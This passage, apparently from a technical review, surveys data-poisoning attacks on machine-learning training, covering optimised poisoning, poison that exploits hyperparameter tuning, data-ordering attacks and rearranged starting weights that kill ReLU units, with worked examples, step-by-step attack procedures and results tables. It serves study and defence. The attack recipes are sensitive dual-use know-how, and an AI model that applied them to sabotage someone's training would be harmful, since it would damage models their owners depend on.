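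| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The linear models lost several points of accuracy, while the forest lost almost none. The forest misclassified only 4 to 15 more of the 2,000 test images, a difference small enough to be chance. The SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% wrong labels than with 10%, but this probably means little too, because the study used a single random seed.

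All of these scores come from clean test images, so they don't show whether the models learned the wrong labels. A linear model with 785 parameters per class can't reproduce all 1,600 random errors among 8,000 images, but it can fit some of them, so its lower scores probably reflect both underfitting and overfitting. In the forest, a deep tree can memorise the wrong labels in its training sample, but those errors are scattered at random, so the other trees mostly outvote it when it repeats one on a new image. If that is what happened, the forest fitted many of the wrong labels and still generalised well.

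Random flips also do little damage for the share of labels they change. With 20% of labels flipped, logistic regression on MNIST lost about a third of a percentage point of accuracy for every 1% flipped. Biggio and colleagues lowered their SVM's accuracy by at least ten points with one optimised image, equal to 1% of the training data, though their training set was far smaller.

### Why deep networks usually lose less

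In 2022, Lu and colleagues extended optimised poisoning to full image datasets. Their attack trains a second neural network to produce the poisoned images, thousands at a time. Each update to this generator uses the gradient formula above, and the victim model takes 20 ordinary training steps per update. The poisoned images keep their correct labels and, in the attacks on neural networks, look much like the originals. In 2023 the same researchers published a stronger attack called gradient canceling. The table gives the accuracy lost when the added images amount to 3% of the clean training set.

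| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | 2022 attack | Gradient canceling (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 |

On MNIST, where the comparison is fair, both networks lost less accuracy than logistic regression under every attack. Computing time partly explains this. The back-gradient method needed 2,153 hours to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points, while the 2022 attack took 75 hours to lower it by 1.11. Gradient canceling then did much more damage than the 2022 attack, which suggests that deep networks had held up well partly because the earlier attacks were weak.

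Gradient canceling, like Suya and colleagues' method, starts from a target. The attacker takes a trained network and alters its parameters directly until it performs badly. She then searches for images that would make training stop at those parameters w:

g_clean(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the loss on the clean and the added examples, and ε is the ratio of added examples to clean ones. When the two terms cancel, the total gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays at w.

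This equation also implies a limit for logistic regression that does not apply to least squares, where an extreme example can have a gradient of any size. In logistic regression, the gradient of a poisoned example almost vanishes once the target model classifies it confidently. Measured along the direction of w, a single example can offset at most about 0.28 of the clean data's gradient. A target model that is badly wrong on the clean data therefore needs many poisoned examples, and below a certain ratio of poisoned to clean examples, no choice of poison can produce it. A similar bound holds for the cross-entropy loss in neural networks.

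Lu and colleagues estimate this threshold at ε = 1.29 for their ResNet-18 target, or 129 added images for every 100 clean ones. The target is 21.69 percentage points less accurate than the clean network. Adding only 3 images for every 100 clean ones (ε = 0.03) lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, nearly two-thirds as much. The threshold applies to reproducing one particular bad model, so an attacker who only wants lower accuracy can add far fewer images.

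The 2023 figures also have a weakness, because the attacker could use pixel values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the normal range, the drop in accuracy with 3% poisoning fell from about 23 points to 11.28 for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional network. Both reduced drops are still well above the 2022 results.

Lu and colleagues reran Biggio and colleagues' SVM attack and the back-gradient attack with the share of poison fixed at 3%, and both became less effective as the training set grew. The most dramatic early results came from training sets of 100 or 1,000 images, whereas researchers usually train deep networks on tens of thousands. Some of the apparent robustness of deep networks is therefore due to their larger training sets.

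A large network can also absorb bad examples individually, as the cubic curve absorbed the bad point, with less effect elsewhere. Lu and colleagues found that adding as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones lowered the accuracy of their two MNIST networks by only 0.1 and 0.07 points. This is hard to reconcile with Baygorrea and Gomes's digit network, which ended up 13 points worse with 20% wrong labels. The amount of training may explain part of the difference, because that network lost accuracy only with long training, 200 epochs in all, while Lu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with larger batches. The studies also chose wrong labels differently, as Lu and colleagues used a fixed rule that turned a 3 into a 7, for example, instead of drawing them at random.

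Lu and colleagues measured the damage from the optimised attacks by test accuracy, which doesn't show whether the networks fitted the poison. The theory behind gradient canceling suggests underfitting, because a target with a large gradient on the clean training data hasn't fitted those data. But at 3% the network doesn't reach the target, and it may have fitted both the clean and poisoned images while drawing poor boundaries between them. Accuracy on the clean training images would show whether it underfitted.

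An attacker often doesn't know which model the victim will use. In the 2022 experiments, poison made against logistic regression lowered the MNIST networks' accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Poison made against the convolutional network transferred much better. It lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by 1.47 points and logistic regression's by 3.22, a bigger drop than the poison designed for logistic regression caused in that model. The attacker therefore does better to target the more complex model, if she has the computing time.

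More recently, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues extended optimised poisoning to deep networks that predict a number instead of a class, which they believe nobody had studied before. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports crafted examples that reduce a network's accuracy on MNIST, and the drop is still substantial after five epochs. The attack impairs the network's ability to learn, so it is a clearer case of underfitting than attacks that move a decision boundary.

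## Attacks that act through the choice of regularisation

Biggio and colleagues held the strength of regularisation fixed when they attacked the SVM, but engineers normally tune it to their data. Poison in those data may change the value they choose. Poison can therefore harm a model both by moving its parameters directly and by leading the engineer to penalise them too little or too much. Tuning can also work against the attacker, because a well-chosen penalty limits how far a few bad examples can move the model.

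### L1 and L2 penalties

Regularisation adds a penalty on large parameters to the training loss. L2 regularisation penalises their squares, so training minimises

L_train(w) + (λ/2) Σ w_j²

L1 regularisation penalises their absolute values:

L_train(w) + λ Σ |w_j|

The L2 penalty is tiny for small parameters and grows quickly for large ones, so it shrinks the large ones and spreads weight over many features. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small a parameter is, so it sets many parameters to exactly zero. In linear regression, the L2 version is called ridge regression and the L1 version LASSO, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties. A feature whose parameter is zero does not affect the prediction, so engineers also use LASSO to select features.

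The strength λ is a hyperparameter, a setting that the engineer fixes before training. The engineer chooses it using the loss on a validation set, because the training loss is never higher at λ = 0 than with a penalty. When data are scarce, engineers often use k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into k parts, train on all but one, measure the loss on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once.

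In the three-point regression from the previous section, an L2 penalty changes the slope to

w = Σ x_i y_i / (Σ x_i² + λ)

On the clean points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), λ = 0 gives the correct slope of 1. A penalty of λ = 32 makes the model underfit. The slope falls to 14/46, or about 0.30, and the line predicts 0.9 at x = 3 instead of 3.

### What a penalty can repair

Suppose an attacker adds the point (4, 12), which lies 8 above the true line. Without a penalty, the slope rises to 62/30, or 2.07. Setting λ = 32 brings it back to 62/62 = 1, but the same value ruined the fit to the clean data, so no single λ is right for both datasets.

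If the attacker adds (4, −4) instead, 8 below the line, the slope is −2/(30 + λ), which is negative for every λ and moves closer to zero as λ grows. An engineer with some trusted points on the line y = x would find that the error on them keeps falling as λ increases. Even the best choice of λ therefore gives a model that underfits badly, predicting roughly zero everywhere.

| Training data | Slope at λ = 0 | Slope at λ = 32 | Best λ on trusted points | Slope at the best λ |
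|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean points | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| With (4, 12) added | 2.07 | 1.00 | 32 | 1.00 |
| With (4, −4) added | −0.07 | −0.03 | No finite value | Approaches 0 |

At λ = 0 the two bad points do equal damage, since each moves the slope by 32/30. An attacker who assumes that λ will stay at zero has no reason to prefer either. If she expects the engineer to tune λ on clean data, (4, −4) is the better choice, because tuning removes all the squared error caused by (4, 12) but only about 12% of that caused by (4, −4).

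Tuning λ on trusted points also limits what the attacker gains from a more extreme point. At λ = 0, the point (4, −40) causes about 30 times the squared error that (4, −4) does. When λ is tuned, both attacks produce a slope of zero and the same error.

### Choosing the poison and λ together

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, built this interaction into the attacker's problem. The defender has a trusted set, D_val, and uses it only to choose λ. The attacker knows the training data, the model and even the trusted set, but can't alter the trusted set. The problem is

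min over λ, max over D_p of L(D_val, w*), where w* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w) + penalty(λ, w)

The inner problem is again ordinary training. In the outer problem, the defender tries to lower the loss on the trusted set while the attacker tries to raise it.

Read literally, the formula has the defender commit to λ before the attacker responds, whereas a real engineer tunes λ after the data arrive. The method looks for a saddle point, where neither side gains from a small change of its own. It works as follows:

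1. Copy some training images, flip their labels, and put them in place of an equal number of clean images.
2. Use back-gradient descent to estimate how the trusted loss depends on every poisoned pixel and on λ.
3. Move the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the trusted loss, and λ in the direction that lowers it.
4. Train again from the start and repeat, for 120 to 180 rounds.

If training reaches its minimum, the previous section's gradient formula for a poisoned example also works for λ. With an L2 penalty it becomes

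dL_val/dλ = −w · H⁻¹ · ∇_w L_val

Here H is the Hessian of the training loss, including the penalty. With (4, 12) in the training set and λ = 0, w is 2.07 and H is 30. The last factor is positive because the slope is too steep for the trusted points. The whole gradient is therefore negative, so raising λ lowers the trusted loss.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on three binary classification tasks. The attacker controlled between 0 and 35% of the training images, in steps of 350 images. For CIFAR-10, each set of 350 images required optimising 1,075,200 colour values at once. The victims were logistic regression and small neural networks with two hidden layers. All results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

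| Task | Training images | Trusted images | Test images | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 8 | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 25,393 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers or pullover | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 25,393 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or frog | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 198,785 |

They compared four ways of setting the penalty, and made a separate attack against each. The large fixed L2 penalty had a strength of 1,000 for logistic regression on the two simpler datasets and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. (The paper's own λ is the logarithm of this strength.) The outcome for logistic regression was:

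| How the defender sets λ | Test error on clean data | Test error under heavy poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low | Rises sharply |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises sharply |
| Large fixed value | Higher, because the model underfits, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Learned on the trusted set with the poison present | Low | Rises moderately, to about the level of the large fixed value |

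As the second row shows, experiments with a fixed λ can mislead because a value that suits clean data is usually small and gives little protection against poisoning. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let λ adjust to the poisoned data, it rose with the share of poison and then levelled off. L1 and L2 penalties reduced the damage by similar amounts.

The neural networks behaved in the same way, and the penalty helped them even more than it helped logistic regression, probably because a flexible model gives an attacker more ways to bend the decision boundary. When each layer had its own λ, the values for the later layers rose faster at first, which suggests the attack acted most strongly there. However, test error was much the same as with a single λ for the whole network.

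In an earlier version of the work, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on 512 examples to tell dogs from fish. With almost no regularisation penalty, test error rose to as much as 12% when 16.6% of the training data were poisoned. With a learned λ, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once about 10% of the data were poisoned.

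The large fixed penalty kept test error fairly steady under attack because it pushed the classifier towards relying on class averages, which a single poisoned image can shift only slightly. As λ grows, the weights of logistic regression shrink towards zero, but only their direction matters for choosing between two classes. When the classes are the same size, that direction approaches the difference between the two classes' average images. The resulting classifier is crude but stable, unlike the regression line, which becomes useless as its slope approaches zero.

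This suggests that the harm left after tuning is mostly underfitting. When a large share of the training data was poisoned, the tuned models performed about as well as the heavily penalised ones, which already underfitted clean data. Accuracy on the clean training images would confirm or rule this out, but the experiments measured only test error.

### An earlier attack on feature selection

The 2023 results contradict the more pessimistic findings of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* They attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, trained to detect malicious PDF files from 114 keyword counts per file. The training sets were small, with 300 files each, and the attacker added up to 75 more, or 20% of the enlarged set.

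LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%, and the errors of the other two rose slightly less. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did far less harm. An attacker with only a similar dataset did about as well as one who could see the real training data.

Xiao and colleagues also measured which features survived, using Kuncheva's consistency index. It compares two selections of k features out of d that have r features in common:

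I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

The index is 1 when two selections are identical and 0 when they overlap only as much as expected by chance. With 30 features chosen out of 114, chance gives an overlap of about eight. For LASSO, the index between the clean and poisoned selections fell to near zero with less than 5% poison, so they overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

Ridge regression resisted poisoning best. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it spreads weight more evenly over the features, which reduces the influence of each training example. They point out that the robustness engineers often attribute to L1 regularisation is robustness to random noise. Poisoned examples instead push the model consistently in one direction, and a model that relies on few features is easier to push.

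Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call the 2015 results overly pessimistic because Xiao and colleagues kept λ constant as the poison increased. Their own comparison supports this, since an optimised attack did much more damage when λ was chosen on clean data than when it was chosen on the trusted set with the poison present. But they didn't repeat the PDF experiment, and their training sets were more than 16 times as large. Their defender also had at least 500 trusted examples for tuning, more than the whole training set in the PDF study. The 2015 results may still be realistic for a defender with no trusted data.

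Tuning λ also did not fully protect feature selection. In the 2023 experiments, the consistency index fell as poison increased, whatever the penalty. With a learned λ, the index was generally between its values for no penalty and for a large penalty. This is unsurprising, because the defender chose λ to reduce error, and a model can keep its error low while relying on different features.

How much the attacker needs to know depends on the problem. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that there is a LASSO problem that is very likely to be safe from an attacker who can't see the dataset, but highly vulnerable to one who can. Each dataset in this problem has an "unstable" feature that a few bad examples can make LASSO select, and the attacker has to see the data to find it. This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding about substitute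 data, because the proof shows that such problems exist, not that they are common, and the PDF task was evidently not one of them.

### Tuning on poisoned data

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks…with the Right Hyperparameters*, advise organisations that train on untrusted data to adjust their hyperparameters regularly. This advice depends on having clean data to tune on, because ordinary cross-validation puts poisoned points in the validation folds as well as the training folds, and tuning then favours models that predict those points.

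The regression example shows how this goes wrong. Cross-validation leaves out each of the three good points and (4, 12) in turn, and tests the fit on the point left out. With λ = 32, the fit predicts each good point perfectly. When (4, 12) is left out, the slope is 0.30 and the prediction at x = 4 is 1.2 instead of 12, a squared error of 116.3. With λ = 0, the squared errors on the good points total 28.2, but the prediction at x = 4 rises to 4 and the squared error there falls to 64. The total is 116.3 for λ = 32 and 92.2 for λ = 0, so cross-validation picks λ = 0, which has the lowest total of all non-negative values, and the slope stays at 2.07.

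When the bad point is (4, −4), every left-out error falls as λ grows, so cross-validation flattens the line completely. One bad point can therefore leave λ far too low or drive it up without limit, depending on where the attacker puts it.

Statisticians have encountered the same problem with outliers that were not planted by an attacker. According to *Stable and Robust Hyper-Parameter Selection Via Robust Information Sharing Cross-Validation* (2024), cross-validation tends to be highly unstable even for penalised regression methods designed to resist outliers, and measurement error alone can make the simple leave-one-out version fail for LASSO.

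One remedy is to ignore the largest errors when comparing settings. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) recommends this for choosing β, a setting that makes training less sensitive to contaminated examples. More contamination calls for a larger β, but engineers usually don't know how much of the data is contaminated, so the paper suggests the β with the lowest cross-validated trimmed error.

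In the regression example, dropping the largest of the four errors leaves a total of zero at λ = 32 and 28.2 at λ = 0. Trimming therefore selects the right λ for (4, 12), but it doesn't help with (4, −4), because the three remaining errors still fall as λ grows.

An attacker can also keep the poisoned points close enough to the clean data that they don't produce the largest errors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) show that a defence that discards points with large errors can then remove genuine points and keep the poisoned ones. Trimmed cross-validation could fail in the same way.

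### Why more trusted data did not always help

A larger trusted set does not always lower test error, even though it should give the defender a better estimate of the right λ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this in 2023 by varying the size of the trusted set for logistic regression while keeping the training and test sets fixed. A larger trusted set lowered test error on CIFAR-10 when the defender learned λ, but on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test error was lower with a smaller one.

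This happens because the attacker is assumed to see the trusted set and optimises her poison to raise the loss on it. If the set is small, the poison overfits to those examples and does less harm on the test images. A larger set gives her a better picture of the data on which the model will later be used. When there was no regularisation penalty, and so only the attacker used the trusted set, a larger set made the attack stronger on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST.

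The result therefore doesn't mean that engineers should collect less clean data. If they keep the trusted set secret, extra examples should help only them, though an attacker can still collect similar data. Even when the attacker knew the trusted set, a learned λ did better than no penalty in every experiment, particularly against strong attacks.

### Stronger penalties against backdoors

A larger λ does not weaken every kind of poisoning. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) analyses backdoors in ridge regression on random data, where some examples carry a trigger and a false label. The share of poisoned examples affected the backdoor's success far more than λ did, but with about 1% poison and other settings chosen to resemble MNIST, the backdoor tended to succeed more often as λ increased. A larger λ reduces both the average shift that the trigger causes in the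 model's output and the random variation in that output. If the variation shrinks faster, the trigger moves more inputs across the decision boundary.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a related penalty, on how sharply the loss changes with the input. In linear regression, this penalty amounts to a larger λ. In deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the penalty made backdoors less successful, but each increase in it lowered test accuracy. Granziol also proved that, for a class of regression models that approximates wide neural networks, a stronger penalty of this kind always worsens the fit to the training data.

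## Attacks on the order of the data and the starting weights

An attacker can lower a model's accuracy while leaving every example and label correct. Engineers normally shuffle the training data and draw the starting weights at random, but they rarely check that the results are random. An attacker who controls the code for either step can choose a harmful order or harmful starting weights instead.

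### Why order and starting point matter

Suppose we train the line y = wx again, with half the squared error as the loss, on two points that no single slope fits, (1, 0) and (1, 2). The best slope is 1. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. If (1, 0) comes first, the line already fits it, so w stays at 0 until (1, 2) moves w to 1. In the opposite order, (1, 2) moves w to 1 and then (1, 0) lowers it to 0.5.

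The order matters because each step moves the parameters, and the next gradient depends on where they are. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of two batches at the starting weights w, and H_A and H_B for the Hessians of their losses. Training on A and then B gives approximately

w − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

If B comes first, the last term becomes η² H_A g_B and the other terms stay the same. For the two points above, the last term is 0 in one order and −0.5 in the other, which accounts for the whole difference between the two results.

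The learning rate η is usually small, so swapping two batches does little. However, LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, points out that the effects of batch order mostly cancel when the order is random and accumulate when they keep pointing the same way. Over 10,000 steps, equal pushes in one direction add up to 10,000 times a single push, while equal pushes in random directions typically add up to about 100 times.

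Starting weights matter because gradient descent only follows the local slope of the loss downwards. A neural network's loss has many low points, some of which generalise much better than others, and flat regions where the gradient is zero. The starting weights can determine which low point training reaches, or whether the weights change at all.

### Reordering the data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, introduced attacks that change only how stochastic gradient descent (SGD) receives its data. The malicious code sits somewhere between the stored data and the model, for example in the operating system, the disk or the software that samples batches. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or any prior knowledge of the data. The attack works as follows:

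1. During the first epoch, pass the data on unchanged, keep a record of them, and train a substitute model on the same batches.
2. From the second epoch on, compute the substitute's loss on everything in the record.
3. Sort the data by that loss and send them to the victim in the new order, for example from low loss to high.

Batch reordering changes the order of the batches but not their contents. Batch reshuffling sorts the individual examples and cuts the sorted list into new batches, so that some contain only easy examples and others only hard ones. The table gives the range over four sorting rules, with 32 examples per batch. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and AG News is a collection of news articles grouped by topic.

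| Data | Accuracy | Normal training | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training | 95.5% | 99.4–99.6% | 17.4–23.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Test | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Training | 99.96% | 100% | 96.1–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Test | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News | Training | 93.1% | 94.0–96.3% | 94.1–98.9% |
| AG News | Test | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

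On CIFAR-10, reordering the batches made ResNet-18 overfit, so it fitted its training images better than usual but did worse on new ones. Reshuffling the examples made it underfit, and it learned almost nothing. The reshuffling figures understate the damage because they come from each model's best epoch, which was the first, before the attack began. After that, the image models performed close to chance. The high training scores for CIFAR-100 seem inconsistent with this explanation, since a network would be unlikely to fit 99% of those images in one epoch.

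Reshuffling images between batches does more damage than reordering existing batches because it makes the batches differ more. The average gradient of 32 randomly chosen images varies only about 18% as much as the gradient of a single image, so an attacker who only reorders random batches has little variation to exploit.

A further experiment suggests that the overfitting came mostly from repeating identical batches rather than from their order. The reordering attack replays the first epoch's batches, which also freezes the random crops and rotations that engineers apply to images to add variety. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new batches every epoch and reordered those, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to between 89.4% and 90.3%. With new batches, the reshuffling attack remained just as destructive on CIFAR-10, but test accuracy on CIFAR-100 recovered to about 57–62%.

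A short attack can also have a lasting effect. In another experiment, the attacker interfered only in the tenth epoch, and the data came in random order the rest of the time. Sorting the batches from low loss to high in that one epoch still reduced accuracy at epoch 100 by 3%.

LeDoux gives a more extreme example of the effect of data order. Networks were trained to add two numbers modulo 9,973, using 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. All the networks had the same starting weights and training pairs. The network given a new random order every epoch memorised the training set but scored only 0.30% on new pairs after 5,000 epochs. The network given the pairs sorted by their answer scored 0.02% even on the training set. The network given the same random order every epoch reached 99.5% on new pairs by epoch 659.

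Changing only the order of the data produced overfitting, underfitting and good generalisation. In the sorted data, each batch covered only eight or nine consecutive answers, so each step pulled the network towards a few answers and the next pulled it towards others. But the task is artificial, and LeDoux ran the shuffled and sorted versions with a single random seed. On an easier version of the task with a much smaller modulus, where the training set covered 26.5% of the possible pairs instead of 0.3%, the network trained on shuffled data also generalised.

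In language models, the reported effects of data order have so far been more selective. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares deliberate orderings of the training text, none meant to do harm, in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. One ordering improved accuracy on a test of question grammar by about nine percentage points on average, though not in the largest model. Another lowered accuracy on some tests of words such as quantifiers.

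### How a ReLU unit dies

The best-studied attacks on starting weights exploit a weakness of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through a simple function. The ReLU function is

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU leaves a unit's input sum z unchanged when it is positive and replaces it with zero when it is negative. When z is negative, a small change to the unit's weights leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero and the training step doesn't change them.

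It is normal and even useful for a unit to be inactive on some examples, but a unit that is inactive on every training example stops learning. Engineers call such a unit dead. Suppose a unit has weights of −0.4 and −0.6, no bias, and two pixel values between 0 and 1 as inputs. Its sum is never positive, so no image can activate it and the loss gradient will never change its weights. If a whole layer dies, the layers before it also stop learning, and the layers after it receive only zeros, so the network gives every image the same answer.

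This also happens by accident. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) notes that random starting weights can shut down an entire layer, and that this is more likely in deeper networks. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) found that units can also die later, however the engineer chooses the starting weights. But *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that units rarely stay dead throughout training, and shows in a small model how a unit that is inactive on one example can become active on the next.

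### Rearranging the starting weights

Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, showed how to kill units on purpose by moving the starting weights around without changing their values. Suppose two successive layers have two units each, no biases, and the weights −2, −1, 1 and 2. Both inputs are 1. The attacker arranges the weights as follows:

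1. In the first layer, she gives one unit the weights −2 and −1 and the other 1 and 2. The sums are −3 and 3, so the units output 0 and 3.
2. In the second layer, she puts the positive weights on the connections from the first unit, where they multiply 0, and the negative weights on the connections from the second. The sums are −6 and −3, so both units output 0.

If she had put the second layer's weights the other way round, the outputs would have been 3 and 6. The mean, variance and histogram of the weights are the same in both cases, so checking these standard summaries would not reveal the rearrangement. In a large layer, such an arrangement would almost never arise by chance. The attacker doesn't need the training data, as long as the inputs are mostly positive, as pixel values usually are.

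A network that learns nothing would make its owner suspicious, so Grosse and colleagues tried two milder versions. In soft knockout, the attacker varies the share of weights that she treats as small and groups together. This gave little control over the result. On Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks failed completely when the share was above 30%, but at 20% most reached normal accuracy after some extra training. If a few units could still learn, the network usually recovered.

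The shift attack is easier to control. The attacker separates negative from non-negative weights, then shifts the pattern by a few positions, which leaves a chosen number of units active. With four or eight active units, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from over 90% to about 50%, while twelve were enough for normal accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a small convolutional network fell from 65% to about 50% or below. These results are fairly reliable because Grosse and colleagues trained 50 networks with different random seeds for each setting.

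Training and test accuracy generally stayed close together, because the few remaining units couldn't memorise the data. The attack therefore causes underfitting. The victim may well blame something else. Grosse and colleagues read the replies to 115 questions on programming forums about networks that performed badly. Most replies suggested looking for a bug, improving the data or changing the model, and only four could have led someone to discover rearranged weights.

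### Killing units through the data

*Let the Neurons Die* attacks the same weakness without changing the victim's weights. Qiu, one of the researchers, had asked in an earlier survey whether attackers could cause vanishing gradients. The researchers tested their attacks on a small fully connected network trained on MNIST for five epochs.

The first attack changes only the order of the data. The attacker builds a short opening sequence from a pool of 5,000 training images. To fill each position, she tries every unused image in the pool. For each trial, she resets the network to its starting weights, trains it on the sequence so far plus the candidate, and adds up the weights in one layer. She then chooses the image that gives the lowest total, because lower weights make units more likely to receive negative sums. A sequence of 100 images takes about 495,000 trials. The rest of the 60,000 training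 images follow this sequence.

| Images in the opening sequence | Test accuracy after one epoch | Test accuracy after five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal training) | 92.96% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 95.04% |

Ordering 100 images lowered the final accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04%, or 89 more errors on 10,000 test images. All the attacked networks kept improving. The researchers ran each condition only once, and ordering 50 images did less harm than ordering 20, so chance may explain part of these small differences.

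Their second attack adds synthetic images and did far more damage. The attacker first puts her own copy of the network into a bad state, either by training it on the 75-image sequence or by soft knockout. She then uses gradient inversion, a technique that researchers originally developed to reconstruct private images from the gradients that participants share in federated learning. Starting from that bad state, she computes a reference gradient g for one digit, c, and adjusts the pixels of a synthetic image x to minimise

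1 − cos(∇loss(x, c), g) + a penalty on unnatural images

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, so the finished image pushes the weights the way the reference gradient does. The attacker labels the image c and repeats this until she has 200 images, about 0.33% of the training set. The victim shuffles them in with the ordinary data and trains a separate network from its own random starting weights.

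Images made from the ordering state and labelled with any digit except 9 reduced final accuracy to about 86–88%, compared with about 96% for clean training. Those labelled 9 had almost no effect. With images made from the soft-knockout state, any digit except 6 or 9 gave a final accuracy of about 87%. The network with images labelled 9 recovered in the fourth epoch, and the one with images labelled 6 rose from about 86–87% to 94–95% in the fifth. When the researchers used 200 images for every digit at once, 2,000 in all, accuracy recovered to near normal with either set.

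These recoveries make it unclear how long the damage lasts, since five epochs is a short training run. Each condition was again run only once, and the attack was compared with clean training, not with 200 arbitrary bad images. The attacker also knew the model, the loss function and the training data.

It isn't certain that dead units caused the drop, because the experiments measured only overall test accuracy. The network may have failed on a single digit and classified the others normally. That would give an accuracy of about 0.9 × 96%, or 86%, which is close to what the researchers found, and would also fit the sudden recoveries. Measuring accuracy on each digit separately would settle the question.

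### Starting weights that lead to overfitting

A network with bad starting weights can also fit its training data perfectly and still generalise poorly. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such weights to test a theory rather than to design an attack. They asked whether SGD would still steer training towards simple solutions, as was popularly believed, from a bad start.

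In one experiment, researchers made several copies of every training image, blacked out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the original images with their true labels. An attacker could produce these bad starting weights from the images alone, without knowing the true labels.

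On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy from both this start and a random start, but its test accuracy was 56.0% from this start and 84.8% from the random one. In other combinations of network and dataset, test accuracy dropped by as much as 40 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training, relative to the size of the final weights. The figure was about 0.95 from the random start and 0.21 from the bad one, so the network had made only small changes to the bad model. Training stopped at a solution close to the memorised one, which fitted the true labels but kept much of the old, convoluted decision boundary.

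These runs used plain SGD, without three aids that engineers normally add: data augmentation (here random crops and flips of the images), momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and an L2 penalty. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs for each combination.

| Training aids | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
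| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| L2 penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each aid alone undid most of the damage, and all three together undid all of it. Planting these weights would therefore do little harm to a model trained in the usual way. The table also helps explain why reordered batches cause overfitting. Augmentation alone added 8.5 points when training started from random weights, and an attacker who replays the same crops in every epoch removes much of that benefit.

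Dead units are harder to repair than a memorising network, which still has useful gradients, so extra pressure from augmentation or a penalty can move it to a better solution. A dead unit's loss gradient is zero, and a higher learning rate or momentum only multiplies that zero. An L2 penalty shrinks the unit's weights towards zero but doesn't make the negative ones positive. Grosse and colleagues found that changing the learning rate didn't restore normal accuracy, and that switching to another standard optimiser or method of drawing the initial weights made little difference.

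### Who could do this, and simple remedies

All of these attacks except the one with synthetic images require access to the training process. The attacker could be an employee, a company that trains models for others, or someone who has tampered with a software library the victim uses.

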